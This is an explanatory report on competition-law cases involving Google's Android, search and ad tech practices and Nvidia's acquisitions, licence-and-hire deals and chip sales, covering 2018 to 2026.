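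In July 2018 the European Commission decided that Google had used such conditions illegally to protect its search engine, and fined it €4.34 billion. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018) puts Google's share of general search at more than 90% in most European countries. The Play Store accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices, and Android had more than 95% of the worldwide market, outside China, for mobile operating systems that phone makers can license.

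Apple's iPhone was outside that last market because Apple doesn't license its operating system. The Commission still considered competition from the iPhone, but concluded that it didn't constrain Google enough. iPhones usually cost more, and switching meant losing apps and data. A customer who did switch would probably keep using Google, because it was the default search engine on Apple's devices too. Google paid Apple for that position, and the payments later became a central part of the US case.

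### The three Android practices

Google licensed the Play Store only in a bundle with its Search app and its Chrome browser. Phone makers told the Commission that the Play Store was a "must-have" because users expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves. The Commission treated the bundle as two illegal ties, with the Search app tied to the Play Store from 2011 and Chrome from 2012.

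The harm depended on users sticking with the apps that came on their phones. The Commission compared Android phones with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows devices. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

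Google argued that it needed the bundle to earn back its investment in Android. The Commission replied that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year, that Android devices gave Google valuable data, and that Google would still have earned a lot from search advertising without the bundle.

The second practice concerned altered versions of Android, known as forks. A phone maker that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell even one device running a fork that Google had not approved. This stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork. Google said it was preventing Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The European Commission answered that Google could have set technical standards only for devices that carried its own apps. It also found no credible evidence that forks would malfunction or fail to run apps.

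Google also paid some large phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no other search app on any of their Android devices. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer sells 10 million phones and Google pays it €2 for each, on condition that they all carry only Google's search app. A rival that wants its app on 1 million of those phones has to replace the whole €20 million, or €20 a phone, ten times Google's rate. The Commission concluded that no rival search engine could pay enough and still make a profit. It rejected Google's argument that exclusivity had been needed to persuade companies to make Android devices. Google had dropped the condition by 2014.

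Google appealed, saying that Android had "created more choice for everyone, not less," according to SCL's *Google Fine for Android Dominance Actions*. In September 2022 the General Court upheld the findings on bundling and forks but annulled the one on payments. It found errors in the Commission's as-efficient-competitor calculation, as it had in the Intel case that January, and held that the Commission should have given Google a hearing on that calculation. The court cut the fine by 5%, to €4.125 billion.

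The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. It agreed that the bundle and the ban on forks were capable of restricting competition and rejected Google's claim that they were objectively justified, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). Google cannot appeal any further, according to Horne's *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (2026). The fine is still the largest the EU has imposed in an antitrust case, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*.

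### The US ruling of August 2024

The US government won its case largely because of the payments, the issue on which the Commission had lost. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and a larger group of states followed in December. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act by maintaining monopolies in general search and in the text adverts shown with search results.

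Google's share of US searches grew from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, when it was nearly 95% on mobile devices. Judge Mehta repeated these figures in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. Google held its position partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. It shared advertising revenue with Apple, Mozilla (which makes Firefox), Android phone makers and wireless carriers. These payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. Android partners got a higher percentage if they made Google the default throughout a device, and nearly all the devices covered by these deals were in the highest payment tier.

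Half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded, where Google was also the default. The government did not claim that the Chrome default was illegal, but that default left rivals with even less of the market to compete for.

A search engine uses data on what people type and which results they click to improve its results. The engine with the most users therefore has the most data and can give better results, which attract more users and more advertising money. Google could spend some of that money on further default payments. Mehta found that the contracts strengthened this cycle and had "frozen" the market for more than ten years.

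He applied the four-step test from the 2001 Microsoft opinion. At the first step, he found that the contracts closed the most efficient distribution channels to rivals, kept them from getting the data they needed and discouraged others from investing in search. Closing off half the market would normally be enough even under section 1, so Google had better arguments than the size of the share.

Google's better argument was that its partners chose it because it was the best. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine but found no real contest for the contracts, because Google had "no true competitor" and the contracts lasted for years, so a rival could get a default only by persuading a partner to break one. Google also said that users could easily change a default, but Mehta found that defaults strongly affected which engine people used, above all on phones. Finally, Google said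 that its payments helped partners make better and cheaper phones and browsers. Mehta held that Google had not shown why the contracts had to be exclusive to produce those benefits. As in much of the Microsoft case, the defendant lost at the second step, so the judge had nothing to weigh at the fourth.

On causation, the remaining issue, Mehta applied the lenient test from the Microsoft opinion. The test made it easier for the government to win the case but helped less when the government asked him to break up Google.

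### What Google may no longer do

Google proposed only a three-year ban on exclusive contracts, while the government sought much broader remedies lasting up to ten years. Mehta decided most of the dispute on 2 September 2025 and set a six-year term.

| Government's request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Weak link to the violation, and high risk |
| Sale of Android if competition did not improve within five years | Refused | No evidence that it was feasible or would help |
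| Ban on payments for placement | Refused for now | Severe harm to phone and browser makers |
| Sharing of search data | Granted in part | Takes away some of what Google gained unlawfully |
| Supply of search results to rivals | Granted, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Helps rivals while they build their own technology |
| Screens offering a choice of search engine | Refused | No proof that they increase competition |

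The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia followed on 5 December 2025. For devices sold in the United States, it imposes these main rules:

- Google cannot make a licence for the Play Store or any other app depend on the phone maker also taking Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or one of its generative AI products, such as the Gemini app.
- It cannot pay phone makers or carriers to leave out a rival's search engine, browser or AI product, or refuse them a licence because they carry one.
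- It has to pay for each placement separately. A payment for putting Search on one phone cannot depend on what the manufacturer does with its other phones, or with Gemini.
- Its contracts for placement can last no more than one year.

With separate payments, the rival in the earlier example would only have to beat €2 a phone on the million phones it wanted.

Google had proposed most of these bans itself and had already begun rewriting its contracts to match. It saw no need for a time limit on its deals with phone makers and carriers once they were no longer exclusive. Mehta added one because the length of the old contracts had also kept rivals out. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) noted that AI companies in particular would get a yearly chance to compete for these placements.

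Google can still pay to be the default. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, predicted that a complete ban on payments could move 31% of searches to competitors. Mehta considered this too speculative, partly because she had assumed that phone and browser makers would switch to another engine to replace some of the lost money, and later admitted that they might not do so at once. He also thought that losing Google's money would do "crippling" harm to some of its partners. In 2024 he had ruled that the benefits of the payments did not excuse the exclusive contracts. Counting those benefits in Google's favor a year later was consistent with that ruling, because partners can now take the money without promising exclusivity. However, Google can outbid everyone else once a year. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reported that Mehta promised to reconsider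 a payment ban if the other measures did not substantially restore competition.

### The data Google has to share

Mehta thought banning exclusive contracts would not be enough, because Google would keep the advantages it had built up while they were in force. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of the Google deal, testified that Apple had to choose what was best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google." Mehta wanted to narrow the quality gap between Google and its rivals by making Google share data with "qualified competitors". These are companies that plan to compete in search or search advertising, meet data security standards and pose no risk to national security.

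Competitors can get two kinds of data, at the marginal cost of supplying it. The first comes from Google's index, its catalogue of the web. For every page, Google has to provide the address, the dates when it first saw and last visited the page, a score for how likely the page is to be spam, and a marker for the type of device. A competitor still has to collect the pages itself, but it knows where to find them and which ones it can skip.

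The second kind comes from Google's users. Google must share the data behind GLUE and RankEmbed, two models that help it rank results using records of what people searched for and how they responded. It must do so at least twice, after removing or disguising personal information, but it doesn't have to share the models, its algorithms or its advertising data. Competitors can therefore learn from how Google's users behaved in the past, but they don't get a continuous supply of new data.

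A qualified competitor can also show its own users results supplied by Google, under a five-year licence. In the first year, it can do this for up to 40% of its US searches. The limit falls over the five years so that competitors don't depend on Google permanently. The searches must come from human users, which may exclude some of those that AI products run on their own.

A technical committee, like the one in the Microsoft case, helps the government supervise compliance with these terms. Some terms are still in dispute. Google has told the district court that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

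### Why the order covers AI

The first witness at the 2025 remedy hearing called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness at the first trial had done. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead. He thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity could compete for Apple's default, but that the existing search engines could not.

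Google objected that chatbots were not in either of the monopolized markets and had played no part in the finding against it. In response, Mehta cited the Microsoft remedy of 2002, which covered servers even though the violations concerned browsers and Java. The judge in that case had asked whether the new technology could work similarly to the old and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. Chatbots met that test because they also answer questions on almost any subject. In 2024 Mehta had rejected a similar argument about Branch, a company with a tool for searching inside phone apps, because its chief executive said the tool did not overlap with web search.

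Google was also building AI into its search engine, which made the two harder to separate. The contracts that had protected its search engine could just as easily have protected Gemini. Mehta therefore applied the bans to Google's AI products and rewrote the definition of a competitor so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify for the data.

The judge did not accept Google's claim that AI had already made search competitive. Microsoft believed that adding AI to Bing had made it as good as Google on desktop computers, but no additional phone or browser maker had chosen Bing as its default. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, had shut the engine down because it could not reach enough users.

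The threat from AI widened the range of products that the order covers, but it also made Mehta more cautious. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might one day challenge Google, which gave him some hope that Google would face serious rival bidders for default placement. He took that into account when he refused to ban the payments, one of the measures Google most wanted to avoid.

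### Why Google kept Chrome

Mehta's main reasons for letting Google keep Chrome would have applied even without AI, although Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI for his refusal to break up the company.

The government argued that Chrome accounted for 20% of US searches and that a new owner could offer the browser's default search position to other search engines. Chipty estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. Mehta agreed that the Chrome default helped Google stay dominant and that a court can sometimes order a company to sell something it acquired lawfully.

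Mehta refused to order a sale mainly because of the Microsoft opinion. In that case, the D.C. Circuit held that a court needs a clearer causal connection between the violation and the monopoly to order a break-up than to find a violation. Mehta found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, but so had its quality, innovation and brand. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of that dominance to the illegal conduct. The government also had not shown that the other measures would fail without a sale.

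Chrome was poorly suited to a forced sale. Google had built it rather than bought it, and had not used it to impose the illegal restrictions. More than 80% of its users lived outside the United States, although the case concerned only the US market. The browser relied on Google's computers for sign-in, storage and security, and on private software interfaces for features such as translation and updates. Google's witnesses said a new owner would find these very hard to replace. Although they had an interest in saying so, Mehta found that the risk to users was real.

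Experts disagree about the decision. Melamed (2025) argues in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* that Mehta was right not to order a break-up and generally fitted the remedy to the violation, but was inconsistent in how he ended the default agreements. Melamed was a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division during the Microsoft case and later Intel's general counsel.

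### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In July 2026 the government asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want a ban on payments for default placement, warning that Google could otherwise use the gains from its past anticompetitive conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

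Google wants the whole ruling overturned. It argued in its October brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported. Few lawyers would disagree with that principle, but the parties dispute whether paying for an exclusive default is competition on the merits when no rival can realistically make a better offer. The court had not ruled by early December 2026, and the earliest hearing date the parties had requested was still a few days away.

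### The tie in online advertising

A second US case concerned the software that places adverts on websites. Publishers use an ad server to manage the advertising space on their pages and an ad exchange to auction that space to advertisers. Google owned the leading product of each kind. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of a federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied the two products through its contracts and the way it connected them. A publisher that wanted real-time bids from Google's exchange also had to use Google's ad server.

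Google argued that US companies generally have no duty to help their competitors, so it did not have to make its exchange work with competitors' servers. Brinkema replied that the case was about restrictions on Google's own customers, the publishers. That distinction limits a defence that Qualcomm had used successfully when it refused to license rivals. A company may be free to refuse to deal with its competitors and still break the law by making its customers take a second product.

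The government wanted Google to sell parts of its ad tech business. In September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale and instead ordered a long list of changes to Google's conduct. The changes limit Google's ability to favour itself and the adverts that pass through its own servers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The Justice Department praised the order but left open whether it would appeal against the refusal to break up the business, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported.

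Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found that Google broke the law and then let it keep the means of doing so. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. His criticism fits the advertising case better than the search case, because Google had illegally tied its two advertising products together but had not used Chrome to impose its illegal search contracts.

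## Nvidia's acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals, 2019 to 2026

Courts hesitate to split up a dominant company, as both Google remedy rulings showed, but merger law lets authorities act before two companies combine. In 2019 Nvidia mostly sold graphics chips. Since then it has bought a maker of networking gear and several software companies, tried to buy the processor designer Arm, and paid billions to license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff without buying the start-up.

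Authorities worried that Nvidia would use its control of one product to hurt rivals in another. Most of these companies did not compete with Nvidia, so those deals did not leave customers with fewer suppliers.

### Mellanox

In March 2019, Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company that made adapters, switches and cables for linking servers in a data centre. Large AI models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

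The EU cleared the deal that December without conditions. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019) considers two possible ties, including one in which Nvidia would supply Mellanox's InfiniBand, a very fast type of network, only to customers who also took its graphics chips. Many customers had no good substitute for InfiniBand, and the Commission could not rule out a tie by contract. But no more than 30% of Nvidia's data-centre chip revenue came from servers that used InfiniBand, so AMD and Intel could still compete for the rest. Nvidia also needed early information about new processors from Intel and AMD, which together sold 97% of server processors, and the Commission thought Nvidia would not risk losing that information. This restraint has since weakened because Nvidia now makes its own server processors.

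In the second possible tie, Nvidia would use its graphics chips to sell networking gear. Nvidia argued that it earned far more per server from graphics chips than Mellanox did from networking, so a tie would put too much profit at risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the profit per server is $10,000 on the chips and $1,000 on networking. The tie would be profitable only if Nvidia gained more than ten networking customers for each chip customer it drove away.

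That argument works only if chip customers have alternatives to Nvidia. The Commission put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips at 90% or more, and every customer that answered the question had bought its graphics chips from Nvidia between 2017 and 2019. Nvidia argued that the market should also include Google's in-house chips. The Commission disagreed because most customers said they would not rent such chips even if servers with graphics chips became more expensive. AI developers might well answer differently today.

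### China's seven conditions

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox in April 2020, after a year-long review that focused on the risk of tying. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) gives the market shares behind SAMR's decision.

| Product | Seller | Worldwide share | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips used as accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
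| Specialised networking equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR attached seven conditions and published five of them:

- Nvidia could not force Chinese customers to take graphics chips and networking gear together, or stop them from buying either one alone. It also could not give customers who bought only one of them worse prices, service or software, according to Conventus Law (2020).
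- It had to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and let customers build up stocks for up to a year.
- Its chips had to keep working with other companies' networking gear, and Mellanox's gear with other companies' chips.
- Mellanox's communication software had to stay open source.
- Nvidia had to protect rivals' confidential information and keep its chip and networking teams apart.

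The first condition is stricter than US tying law because it also bans bundling through price. A customer who buys only the chips must not pay more for them than one who buys both products. Akin Gump thought the terms on stockpiling and open source were partly meant to protect Chinese customers if the United States tightened its export controls.

The United States repeatedly tightened its export controls on chips. In December 2024, a week after one round of new controls, China's antitrust regulator, SAMR, opened an investigation of Nvidia. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law and the conditions SAMR had set when it approved the Mellanox acquisition. It said it would investigate further before deciding on a penalty, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). The announcement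 came while US and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid, as Bloomberg Law's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted.

Nvidia later told investors that the finding concerned its compliance with US export controls, which required it to sell less powerful products to China. If so, SAMR is accusing Nvidia of breaking the supply condition, not the ban on tying, and Nvidia could hardly have obeyed both governments. In November 2025 the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but SAMR had not announced a final finding by December 2026, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Since April 2026 Nvidia has been able to ask SAMR to remove the conditions, but they remain binding until SAMR agrees.

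On 2 December 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. The Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia had promised not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. Teter said China did not want the technology to become American and no longer available to Chinese customers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman called this "a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party." But SAMR had disclosed in 2020 that two conditions were confidential, so only their content was secret. The promise was probably one of them, since the Associated Press describes it as redacted in documents.

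A rule about where technology may be located protects China's supply but does little for competition between chip makers. The Mellanox case is therefore a poor guide to how a US or European court would judge Nvidia, although the published ban on tying describes the same conduct that American officials are now asking about.

### Arm

Arm designs processors but does not make or sell the chips itself. It licenses its designs to most of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion.

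The FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It alleged that Nvidia would control Arm technology that its rivals needed for three kinds of product: processors for cloud servers, networking chips that take over work from a server's main processor, and computers that help drivers steer and brake. In the FTC's view, Nvidia could harm those rivals without refusing them a licence, by delaying new designs, charging more for them or giving less technical help. Arm's customers also told Arm about their future products, and the FTC feared that Nvidia would gain access to that information.

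Suppose Arm earns $20 million from a rival's server chip, and Nvidia would earn an extra $100 million if that chip reached the market a year late (both figures are invented). An independent Arm would help the rival because it wants the $20 million. If Nvidia owned Arm, the combined company would delay the chip, giving up $20 million to gain $100 million.

CMA (2021), a report by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, had already reached a similar conclusion. It found that Nvidia would have the ability and the incentive to foreclose rivals by restricting their access to Arm's designs or by making related products work less well together. Nvidia promised to keep Arm's licensing open to everyone, but the authority did not think a promise about conduct would solve the problem. Such a promise would have been hard to enforce, because an outsider can rarely tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary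 one.

Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, about six months before the FTC's trial was due to begin, so no judge ruled on the theory.

### Run:ai

In April 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported price of about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides a pool of graphics chips among many users and jobs. Run:ai had too little revenue for the deal to need approval under the EU's ordinary thresholds, but Italy's competition authority, which could call in smaller deals, referred it to the European Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

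The Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions in December 2024. It concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre graphics chips, and it examined whether Nvidia might make those chips work badly with software that competed with Run:ai's. It cleared the deal anyway because Run:ai did not have a strong position among suppliers of such software and customers would still have credible alternatives that worked with Nvidia's chips.

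The US Justice Department has looked at the same purchase as part of its wider inquiry. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the department has also reviewed Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on many of the world's supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep that software open too.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

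A licence-and-hire deal gives a large company most of what it would want from buying a start-up, without a purchase. It usually has these steps:

1. The large company pays for a licence to the start-up's technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the start-up may sell the same rights to others.
2. It hires the founders and many of the engineers, who sign ordinary employment contracts.
3. The start-up passes much of the money on to its investors and to staff who own shares.
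4. The start-up continues with new managers and fewer people, often in a narrower business.

In the United States, companies must notify the government before one of them acquires shares or assets worth more than a set amount, which was $126.4 million in 2025. They must then wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if the government makes a "second request" for documents. In a licence-and-hire deal, no shares change hands. The FTC treats an exclusive licence as an asset because the seller gives up the right to use or sell the technology, but non-exclusive licences and employees do not count as assets. If the licence is non-exclusive, the companies can therefore announce and complete the deal on the same day.

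Two rules limit this freedom. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies whether or not a deal requires notification, so the government can still sue after the deal closes. The notification rules require officials to ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the transaction.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to choose this structure. A start-up can lose its best people during a year-long merger review, and the buyer may have no use for its offices, customers or debts. It would also be odd to use antitrust law to protect engineers' freedom to change jobs, as in the Silicon Valley cases, and then treat hiring them as suspicious. But unlike a normal job offer, these deals include a payment that lets the old employer's investors cash out.

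### Microsoft and Inflection

The UK authority was the first to rule that a licence-and-hire deal was a merger. The deal was between Microsoft and the AI company Inflection. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models.

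The test in British merger law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection team, its know-how and the licence together met that definition. It then cleared Microsoft's deal in its first, short review, finding that neither Inflection's chatbot, Pi, which had a tiny share of British use, nor Inflection's models put much competitive pressure on Microsoft.

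The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but dropped the matter that same month. The Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. The Inflection decision is a useful precedent for treating a licence-and-hire deal as a merger, but it offers little guidance on a deal in which the start-up was a serious rival, and it does not bind an American court.

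### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped create Google's AI chip. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Ross and several other executives. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives the price as $17 billion, while Stan gives $20 billion. Three months before the deal, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion.

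The Justice Department began asking questions soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that officials were examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks the government would struggle, because antitrust law mostly looks for a change in who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence, which others can also buy, does not change control. This view is too favourable to Nvidia, because Section 7 also covers the purchase of any part of a company's assets. In 1960 a federal court applied it to an exclusive licence to distribute another studio's old films to television. Because Groq's licence is non-exclusive, the government would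 have to persuade a court that such a licence becomes an acquisition when the licensee also hires the people who understand the technology.

Its best evidence would be the price, since Nvidia paid two and a half to three times Groq's entire value for rights that Groq can still sell to others. A buyer has little reason to do that unless it expects the licence and the engineers to be worth more than the company, or wants to remove a competitor. Unlike Mellanox or Run:ai, Groq sold an alternative to Nvidia's chips, in a market where Nvidia's share is about 90%. Groq's small size would not necessarily protect Nvidia, because the D.C. Circuit held in the Microsoft case that a monopolist may not crush rivals that are years away from being real substitutes.

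Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists, that AMD or anyone else can license Groq's designs, and that the engineers Nvidia hired can leave whenever they like. A spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed." Nvidia can also argue that Groq might never have manufactured its chips on a large scale alone, and that Nvidia can bring the technology to far more customers. Google, Amazon and AMD all sell or rent out other chips for inference, so customers still have alternatives.

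Nvidia's arguments about the deal's form are weaker than its arguments about competition. A licence to a chip design is worth much less without the engineers who can develop the next version, so the right to license Groq's technology may not help AMD much. Stanciuc similarly objects that Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did. A court would learn more from the number of engineers who left, and from what Nvidia's managers wrote about why they chose this structure, than from the word "non-exclusive". But even if the deal was a merger in substance, the government would have to show that losing an independent Groq was likely to reduce competition substantially.

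A government win might not change much. The reports mention fines and say that officials are unlikely to try to unwind the deal. The government cannot fine a company for breaking section 7, so a fine would probably be for failing to notify. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of the lower price. A court also cannot order Ross and the other engineers to go back to work for Groq.

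### Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed to an ordinary purchase of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open AI models. Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reported the agreement in September 2026. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, divides the price into $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in equity to keep staff. More than 18 million developers use the site, which holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

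The deal needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and continue supporting other companies' chips, clouds and AI products.

Justice Department officials are asking about control of a key distribution point and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, Stan reported in October, citing Reuters. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Officials are also asking about Nvidia's sales terms, including whether customers got more chips if they bought its networking gear and Groq processors.

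Hugging Face does not sell chips, so any harm would be indirect. Its software libraries let developers run the same model on several makers' chips, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia. Under Nvidia's ownership, support for a new AMD or Google chip could arrive months late, or Nvidia could steer the site's users towards models tuned for its own hardware. Nvidia would also see which models and chips developers were starting to prefer. No authority has alleged that Nvidia plans any of this.

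Nvidia can reasonably reply that favouring its own chips too openly could destroy the value of a company that cost it $12.9 billion. Developers use Hugging Face because it works with everything, and they could easily replace much of what it offers, since anyone can download open models and host them elsewhere. But small delays might not drive developers away, and a promise to keep the site open does not guarantee equal treatment for rival chips. If the Justice Department wants that guarantee, it can ask for a consent decree with terms like China's rules on interoperability, and someone would have to monitor compliance.

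By 29 October the department had not announced a second request or any challenge to the deal. By then Nvidia, which already held a stake in the open-model developer Reflection AI, was also in talks with the company about a larger investment or a takeover.

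## How Nvidia sells its chips, 2023 to 2026

Merger law covers only the companies that Nvidia buys. Nvidia designed its leading chips itself and wrote the software that developers use with them, so authorities also have to ask whether it protects that business unlawfully. Since 2023, French, American and European officials have looked into some or all of four suspected practices: favouring loyal buyers when chips are scarce, pricing chips and networking gear together, discouraging server makers and clouds from using rival chips, and restricting what developers can do with Nvidia's software. None of these authorities had announced a finding against Nvidia on any of the four practices by early December 2026.

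### The French, American and European inquiries

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, which later led to a separate case about Nvidia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In a mid-2024 study of generative AI, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, warned that the industry depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. It also expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in specialised clouds such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing to charge Nvidia.

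Two years later, on 9 July 2026, the authority's head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation." French procedure has several more steps before a decision, though Stanciuc takes the remark as a sign that one is close. Berkani's staff investigate, and a separate board decides. If the staff think Nvidia broke the law, they send it a statement of objections, a formal list of charges. Nvidia then has two months to reply, and the board holds a hearing before it rules. The staff can also propose dropping the case. The authority had announced no decision by early December.

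On 4 December, the Autorité de la concurrence and the French economy ministry hosted a summit in Paris for competition officials from the G7 countries (*G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to the Autorité, the G7 authorities had already discussed the concentrated control of crucial AI inputs at their 2024 summit in Italy. These meetings help authorities compare their thinking, but the authorities do not decide cases there.

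The American inquiry became public in June 2024, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department and the FTC had agreed that the department would handle Nvidia. That September, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia said it had not received one but would gladly answer any questions. Both accounts may be accurate, because journalists often use "subpoena" for a civil investigative demand, a binding request for documents that the department can make before it sues.

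The investigation was still open in November 2026, when Semafor, citing two US officials, reported on several inquiries that could affect Nvidia. *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026) summarises the report. One is an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia. The others concern the server maker Supermicro and a technology company called Megaspeed, and are not evidence that Nvidia took part in anything those companies may have done. Semafor saw no sign that the Justice Department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as its chief executive. That fits the department's usual practice of reserving criminal antitrust charges for cartels.

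The European Commission has made preliminary inquiries but has not announced a formal case about Nvidia's sales practices. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in July 2024 that her staff had asked Nvidia preliminary questions about the "huge bottleneck" in its supply. In December 2024 Reuters reported that the Commission was asking other companies whether Nvidia tied networking equipment to its chips, either by contract or by design. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that European regulators are now examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open, and that ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate Nvidia's purchase of the company.

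### Who gets scarce chips

Customers have often wanted more of Nvidia's best chips than it could deliver, so Nvidia has had to decide who waits. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip maker Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that companies were afraid to be seen talking to Groq in case Nvidia delayed their orders. Ross was trying to sell a competing chip, and he now works for Nvidia. But in September 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials were also asking whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers who used only its technology or bought its complete systems. In October 2026 officials were still asking about the link between chip supply and other purchases.

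Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors on a call in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready to use them.

A late delivery can cost a customer more than a lost discount would. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a cloud company wants 10,000 chips and considers buying 1,000 from AMD for $25,000 each. If it does, Nvidia will deliver the other 9,000 three months late. If each chip would have earned $1,000 a month, the delay would cost the company $27 million, which is more than the $25 million price of the AMD chips.

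- The delay costs the cloud company 9,000 × 3 × $1,000 = $27 million.
- Spread over the 1,000 AMD chips, that is $27,000 each.
- AMD would have to give its chips away and pay the customer another $2,000 for each one it took.

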